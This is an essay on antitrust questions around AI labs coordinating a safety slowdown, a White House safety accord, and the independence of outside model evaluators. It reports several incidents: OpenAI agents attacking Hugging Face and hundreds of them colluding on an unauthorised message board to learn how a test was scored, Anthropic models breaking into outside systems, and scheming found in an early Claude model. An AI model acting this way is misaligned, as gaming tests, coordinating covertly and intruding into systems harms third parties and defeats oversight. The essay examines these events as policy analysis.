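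Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its competitor does. If both act on this reasoning, each earns 6, although each would have earned 8 if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers. By then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

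The dilemma depends on how much a developer loses by delaying alone. If few customers would leave within three months, and the lone delayer earned 7 instead of 1, it would do better to delay even if its competitor launched. Anthropic has since shown that a company can withstand at least a short delay. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is probably much less than he thinks the industry needs, though, and waiting six months alone would be harder.

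OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers should slow down but did not think they had to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, because Lehane was defending talks, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on progress.

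### The cartel charge

On 13 September Aidan Gomez replied to Amodei in an essay on Cohere's website, "Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?". He objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies writing safety standards for the world while deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel and says the companies are using fear to get competition rules relaxed in their favour. He wants standards based on scientific evidence, and he compares the waiver to privileges that American credit-rating agencies and European carmakers once received. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his objection to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

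Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises. It sells AI to banks, telecommunications firms and defence ministries, many of which could buy from OpenAI or Anthropic instead. But if the leaders only slowed down, Cohere would probably benefit, because it would have more time to catch up. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1986 when it held that American television makers could not recover damages for an alleged plot by Japanese competitors to charge high prices, since competitors gain when a cartel raises prices. Gomez's commercial worry makes more sense if the leaders' rules also bind Cohere, or lead its customers to think its models are unsafe. His objection to who writes the standards is therefore stronger than his objection to the slowdown.

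Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. On 15 September he told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. At a later event he said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

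Companies that agree to hold back their products usually give newcomers a chance to take their customers. But if regulation makes entering the market expensive, newcomers stay out and the agreement can last. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore well founded when a rule burdens small firms heavily, but weaker when it exempts them, as Hassabis's July proposal would have done for start-ups. There was also competition to protect. In August, Ferguson had called the contest among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

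Officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws could deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said the law does not forbid genuine collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in autumn 2026, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Some members of Congress were also sceptical, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

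The American Conservative suggests a financial motive. If the leading developers all slow down, each can spend less on training without fearing that a competitor will overtake it. Cutting computing and infrastructure spending by 10% from its rate in the first half of 2026 would save Anthropic about $1.8 billion a year.

The magazine also compares Amodei's plan to the railway cartels that lobbied for published rates, which made it easy to spot members secretly undercutting the others. It argues that inspections of AI developers would expose cheating in the same way. This is a good point, because safety agreements and cartels both tend to collapse when members cheat, and inspectors would help hold either together. Outsiders could learn more about the purpose of a limit on AI development from how it ends. Safety is a believable purpose if developers may resume work as soon as a model passes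 a published test, whereas a limit with no such condition could last as long as it stayed profitable.

### The September class action

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or SpaceXAI's Grok.

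The plaintiffs say the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They say the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier (Eastman, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement for AI*, 2026). They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

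The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest one, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Altman says he agrees with Amodei about pacing, but he does not promise to delay a particular model or stay below a particular speed. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but its own models had just attacked another company, which was reason enough to pause without a deal. The private talks that Lehane described might give the plaintiffs better evidence, if the companies discussed schedules as well as safety.

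Subscribers who sued would also have to prove a loss, which is difficult because it means estimating how good ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. But a private plaintiff who wins can recover three times its loss. If 50 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their losses would total $1.2 billion and the companies would owe $3.6 billion.

None of the allegations has been proved. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the lawsuit as new on 8 November, and the court had apparently not yet ruled on whether it could go ahead.

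### How courts treat claims about safety

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements among competitors simply to fix prices or cut output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without that weighing. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, in which case even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to make it lawful.

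#### Professional Engineers: competition as a danger

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which prevented competitive bidding. The government sued, and the society replied that competing on price would lead engineers to do cheaper and worse work, making bridges and buildings less safe.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. The rule of reason does not allow competitors to make that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. The rule does let a company argue that a restriction helps competition, and the Court left room for professional rules that do so, such as a rule against misleading customers.

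The subscribers make nearly the same point about AI in their complaint, arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". An AI developer could reply that a bad product mainly harms the customer who buys it, whereas a runaway model would harm millions of people who never bought anything from the developer. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' society still lost its case. AI's dangers may be much greater than a bridge's, but that argument is much stronger before Congress than in court.

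#### Hydrolevel: who speaks for a standards body

McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a newer company whose device waited a short time before cutting off the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which nearly every state had adopted. He and his colleagues arranged to ask the society whether the code allowed such a delay. The committee's chairman helped them word the question and then drafted the society's answer.

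The answer implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used that answer to discourage customers from buying it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court reasoned that a standards body will take more care to prevent such abuses if it has to pay for them.

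A joint AI body would run the same risk whenever it interpreted its own rules. Suppose an OpenAI engineer on one of its committees wrote a letter saying that Cohere's method of monitoring customers did not meet the standard. Cohere could lose a contract within days, before the full committee considered the question. The body would reduce this risk if it barred employees of competing developers from writing such letters and published each letter with the affected company's reply.

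#### Allied Tube: the packed vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with members from industry, government, insurance and the fire services, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law with few changes. Insurers often refuse to cover buildings that don't follow it, and many contractors won't install a product that the code leaves out.

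In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in walls and floors, but not plastic conduit for some uses. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed to change that. The company said its product was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was some scientific reason to worry that the plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the association's annual meeting.

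Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel producers to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. They recruited 230 people. Allied signed up 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees of divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Its leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. Few recruits had the technical papers needed to follow the debate, and none spoke.

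The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits' votes, it would have passed easily. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them, so Indian Head sued. A jury found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and could have opposed plastic by less restrictive means, and set damages at $3.8 million before trebling.

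Allied's main defence was that it had been lobbying. American companies may generally ask the government for laws that hurt their competitors, even for selfish reasons, and Allied argued that influencing a code which governments routinely adopt was also lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake, and it was not accountable to voters. The damages also covered only sales that Indian Head lost because buyers followed the code on their own, not because a government had adopted it.

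The Court said that safety standards can do a lot of good when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. It did not tell companies to stay out of setting them. The steel makers may have sincerely feared toxic smoke, but that did not entitle them to buy the vote. They could have published tests of the fumes and argued from them at the meeting.

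The founders of an AI standards body would not need to pack a meeting if they controlled the votes from the start. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a released model, for example, would shut out open-weight models much as the 1980 vote shut out plastic conduit. An open-weight developer could then ask a court to decide whether the founders had based the rule on evidence and whether a milder rule would have protected the public equally well.

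A company that sued over an AI certificate might still lose, because courts have been much less willing to help when a standard is only advice. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled against the maker of a new oil-well part that a trade association had been slow to certify, because buyers could use the part without the certificate. An AI certificate that customers can ignore would probably get similar treatment. If Google refused to offer uncertified models on its cloud marketplace, the case would be much closer to *Allied Tube*.

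### The 2004 act and the missing guidelines

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work pays only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if it loses a lawsuit.

To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of different groups, follow fair procedures, work by consensus and hear appeals. As reported in September, the founders' planned body had no appeals process and no guaranteed place for open-weight developers, so it might not qualify. The act also excludes agreements to divide markets or fix prices. Most importantly, the lower damages apply to the body but not to the competing companies that take part in it. If OpenAI and Google misused a qualifying body to shut out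 a competitor, the body would owe single damages, while OpenAI and Google could still owe triple.

Companies also used to have official guidance. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, saying they would not normally challenge one whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Ferguson, who is very suspicious of an exemption, also condemned the withdrawal, saying it "left millions of businesses in the dark".

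In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. They stopped taking comments in May and had issued no replacement by the summer, according to AI Central. By the autumn the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

Restoring the old 20% threshold wouldn't help the largest developers much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly hold more than that share of the market between them. They also almost certainly exceed the 25% that the think tank ICLE proposed for joint research. The guidelines were more useful for explaining how officials would analyse a larger collaboration. Lawfare suggests that the agencies update that part and say they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned collaboration.

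Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating even when the public would clearly benefit. This is plausible, because a cautious company lawyer may reject a meeting that a court would have allowed. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met for weeks without a waiver, so the fear has not prevented all cooperation.

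### Three kinds of cooperation

#### Sharing incident data

Sharing information about safety failures is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Woodward alluded to this statement in 2026 when discussing AI safety. Under the same approach, Anthropic could tell its competitors how a contractor's mistake connected its test environment to the internet, what its models did next and how to spot the same fault.

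Incident reports shared between developers should leave out prices, customers and launch dates. Some reports would still reveal this information indirectly. If Anthropic reported that its unreleased model had failed a safety test in March, OpenAI could guess that the launch would be late and take longer over its own. An independent organisation could reduce the problem by collecting the reports, removing details about future products, and sending the technical lessons to every developer, including those outside the group. Sharing the lessons widely would help competition as well as safety, because a small developer that never hears about a common flaw is at a disadvantage.

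#### Agreeing on a test

Developers can probably defend working together on a test if they design it fairly and each decides for itself what to do with the results. For example, they might pay for a shared set of hacking tasks and publish the method so that customers could compare models more easily. Easier comparison would improve competition, and courts count that kind of benefit under the rule of reason.

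Agreeing on a passing score is riskier, and agreeing not to sell any model that fails is riskier still. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Developers would have a better defence if outside experts set the score, competitors could comment on the draft and appeal, and the developers could show that failing models were more dangerous. Otherwise, a court would have good reason to suspect that the founders had chosen a score their own models could reach.

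#### Agreeing to delay releases

An agreement to delay releases is the hardest to defend. Customers would get new models later than they would under competition, and the main justification would be that competition moves too fast for safety. That is very close to the argument the engineers lost in 1978. The 2014 statement would help little because it covers technical information and does not settle how companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

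A short delay for a specific repair might survive an antitrust challenge. Suppose three developers find that the same attack gets past all their filters, and they agree to hold new releases for ten days while they build and test a joint fix. Because the delay is brief, serves a project that helps customers, and ends when the fix is ready, a court might accept it as a necessary part of that project. An agreement to double the time between model generations would be far more vulnerable, because delay would be its whole purpose.

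Altman was probably right that companies can begin safety work without an antitrust exemption, and Amodei was right that some forms of pacing need government help. The narrow waiver he described would cover conversations, many of which are already lawful, but it might not protect the slowdown itself from antitrust liability.

The agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop subscribers or state governments from suing, so a dependable exemption for a slowdown would require a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 might already provide one. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive method would work, and officials must approve the plan and attend the meetings. Companies that follow the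 agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical suppliers during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it covers slowing down AI, and using it would involve more supervision than Amodei asked for.

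## The White House accord and the choice of outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised to monitor its own models and to have an outsider check that the monitoring works. Most of this needs no antitrust waiver, because a company can do it without consulting its competitors.

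### What the companies signed

The government calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. It watches especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
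- An internal team: these employees confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: it independently assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is not legally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The accord also names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. The signatories later gave themselves until 31 December to hire an auditor, but each may choose its own.

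The words "as intended" make the outside audit weaker than it sounds. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and it does catch half. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended, and nobody would have asked whether half is enough. The accord leaves that question to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. (Those meetings could raise the antitrust problems that the rest of the accord avoids.)

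Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has often used that law against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The FTC could try the same with safety promises, although it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague one.

The FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. One of its officials confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. An inquiry doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. But unlike an evaluator invited in by a company, the FTC can legally compel the company to hand over documents.

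### Did the companies draft a law they already satisfy?

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A suspicious reader could conclude that the signatories had drafted their own future regulation and made sure they would meet its requirements.

The companies were already doing much of what the accord called for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all taken part in trial risk assessments with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI. Anthropic had announced an outside evaluator 11 days before the signing, and OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee.

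But the companies did not meet every part of the accord. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems that year, so neither developer had kept its models from hacking. METR does not list xAI or Nvidia among its past partners. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any director he disagreed with, even one on a committee meant to be independent.

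The charge is about half right. A law that copied the accord would require few new procedures from the largest developers. They would judge their controls against their own intentions, so they could comply without making their models much safer. The burden on smaller companies would depend on what regulators came to expect. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year, which is twice the revenue of a developer that brings in $100 million annually. A law would not have to require anything close to that, but officials often treat what the leading company does as normal.

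The accord also seems closer to Zuckerberg's views than to Amodei's. Its statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" resembles what Zuckerberg said when he rejected industry-wide coordination, while Amodei had asked for common standards and limits on the pace of progress. The accord looks like the most that all six could accept, so Congress has good reason not to treat it as a finished draft.

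### Four choices that decide whether an evaluator is independent

Whether the outside audit is useful depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, and who may publish its findings or act on them.

A company that selects its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, or replace a strict one the following year, without doing anything corrupt. Paying the evaluator creates a similar pressure, but a company can pay for an evaluation without choosing who does it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, assigns its own examiners to banks and charges the banks for the examinations.

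An evaluator who gets a finished model for two weeks can learn what the model does. To learn whether managers overruled employees who raised the alarm during training, the evaluator would probably also need internal records and permission to talk to staff.

The last choice matters because even an excellent evaluation may have no effect. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. The process worked roughly as it should, but only because Anthropic chose to listen, since Apollo had no power to stop the release.

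### METR, Apollo Research and Accenture

#### METR

METR is funded by donations and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Developers do give it access to their models and a significant amount of free usage, which would be expensive to replace. Its rules on donations seem to have become stricter. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction.

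In September the writer Kevin Bass made a more serious allegation, which Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported without verifying. He claimed that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the foundations that support METR. Moskovitz has confirmed that his foundation holds the shares and says he gets no personal benefit from them, but this doesn't establish that money from the shares reaches METR. METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the two organisations Bass named, though METR says the list is incomplete.

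METR's list of donors includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. So some of METR's money probably comes from a person with a stake in the company. This conflict of interest is weaker than if Anthropic paid METR directly, because Anthropic can't cut off the money if it dislikes a report. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing how much each donor gave.

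The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers be sceptical, but it does not make evaluators more willing to criticise their friends.

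In October Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes. Some removals are sensible, since nobody should publish a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. METR's own rules, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), set six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with developers as well as their technology. But a company could call a finding sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. A neutral arbitrator could decide such disputes, or METR could at least publish how many findings Anthropic made it remove.

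#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", and it wants evaluation to develop as larger, well-established industries have. This is reasonable, because developers can pay engineers far more than a charity can, and Barnes has written that those salaries make it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator that depends on donations may be independent but short of experts. But if the developers being tested pay the fees, an evaluator with few possible customers can't afford to lose many of them.

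#### Accenture

On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had proposed in his essay six days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and speak directly to staff.

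Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. This is not a $1 billion fee from Anthropic to Accenture. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work for now but says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. The deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

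The payment is probably a smaller problem than the business the two companies already do together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and the two companies would form a joint business group to sell Claude-based services to large companies (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants would have a harder time selling it.

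On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions, which are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture does not meet the condition about other business. The letter does not rule out payment by the developer, and nothing public suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings.

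Accenture can afford to lose a client more easily than a small evaluator can. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so Anthropic could not ruin it by leaving. But outsiders have no record from which to judge whether Accenture's managers would risk a fast-growing line of business over a safety report.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | The developer, if METR agrees | The developer | Anthropic |
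| Who pays | Donors; developers supply free usage | Apollo favours paid evaluation | Anthropic, for now |
| What it may see | What the developer allows; internal tools at Anthropic | What the developer allows | Access comparable to an employee's |
| Who may publish | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic published its 2025 advice | No agreed standard for reporting |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None announced |

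All of these evaluators depend on developers for access. Even METR, which has the fewest financial conflicts of interest, can investigate a developer's internal records only with the developer's permission.

### What METR added on the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July gives some idea of how much an invited evaluator can achieve. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were probably responsible. OpenAI said that month that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a test.

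OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

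These findings change what a sensible company would do next. If OpenAI had thought that only a few models were seeking the answers, it might have restricted access to the answers and monitored each agent more closely. Those steps would have done little to stop hundreds of agents from working together to learn how the scoring worked, each of which might look fairly harmless alone.

METR's report also embarrassed the company that had given METR access. This is good evidence that an evaluator can be frank without legal power, at least when the company it evaluates doesn't fund it.

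METR's access had limits, though. It arrived after the attack and looked into an incident that OpenAI already knew about. It also worked from records that OpenAI had kept, and an outsider can't easily tell what is missing from a company's records. OpenAI kept the job of searching for other incidents and notifying the organisations affected.

Hugging Face's own logs provided some protection, because OpenAI could not have hidden an attack that its victim had already announced. But nobody outside noticed Anthropic's three break-ins for months. An evaluator would learn about such an incident only if it could search the company's records itself, before anyone in the company decided there was something to investigate.

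### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

On 8 October the researchers gave their side in public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies sharing any. In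 a letter to OpenAI, the three said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and they urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the violations and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also said it supported the letter's recommendations and would still bring in outside evaluators.

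OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may have good legal reasons not to discuss why it dismissed someone, but its silence makes a pretext hard to rule out. The timing doesn't help much, because people who work closely with an outside evaluator are the most likely to annoy a company that resents the evaluator and also have the most opportunities to share something they shouldn't.

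Whichever account is true, an evaluator that depends on employees for information needs a written rule about what they may tell it. Without one, careful employees will say very little, and anyone who says more may give the company a reason to dismiss them. Existing law doesn't solve this. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who tell a private evaluator. A legislature could extend the protection to reports made to approved evaluators.

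### The comparison with credit ratings

The comparison that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy drew with credit ratings is useful because economists have studied what payment did to the ratings.

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Originally, investors paid for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Photocopiers were probably part of the reason, since an investor could copy a friend's rating book instead of buying one.

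In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. It counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a phrase it did not define. Its staff approved agencies one at a time, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Only a few others gained approval over the next 25 years, and mergers reduced the group to the original three again. Because of the rule, borrowers needed a rating from an approved agency, however accurate its ratings were, and they could choose which agency to pay.

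In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie tested whether bond ratings depend on who pays for them. For a few years in the early 1970s, bond issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, so the economists could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began to charge issuers, and then they rose to match. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from being generous, such as those that promised larger fees. Greater optimism about the economy alone would hardly explain that pattern.

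Competition among rating agencies did not fix the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch won more business from the two larger agencies, the larger agencies' ratings became higher and worse at predicting defaults. An issuer that dislikes one agency's opinion can take its business to another, so adding agencies can increase the pressure on each to please issuers. The government's inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

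Investors could be biased too. A pension fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, for example, could welcome a generous rating that let it buy bonds that pay more. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A rating agency had thousands of customers, whereas an evaluator of frontier models has perhaps ten and would lose far more if one left. And investors eventually find out which bonds default, but a lax AI evaluator may look competent for years because disasters are rare.

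There is also good evidence that a different arrangement works better. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative there in an experiment published in 2013. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

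In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a similar plan, in which a board would assign rating agencies to certain securities instead of letting issuers choose. The SEC completed the study but never adopted the plan.

If Congress wrote the accord into law without changing who selects and pays the auditor, it would repeat what the SEC did in 1975. Developers would legally need a certificate but could buy it from whichever auditor was easiest on them.

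### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the article about AI companies grading their own homework, has proposed what she calls regulatory markets, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

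This would greatly improve what an evaluator can see and do, because a developer that refused to cooperate could lose its regulator and with it the right to operate. It would do much less about selection and payment, since developers would still choose and pay their regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect the threat of losing their licences to keep regulators honest. That should work when accidents are common enough to count, as with self-driving cars. The threat is less reliable for a catastrophe that might happen only once, because the government might not discover a lax regulator until afterwards.

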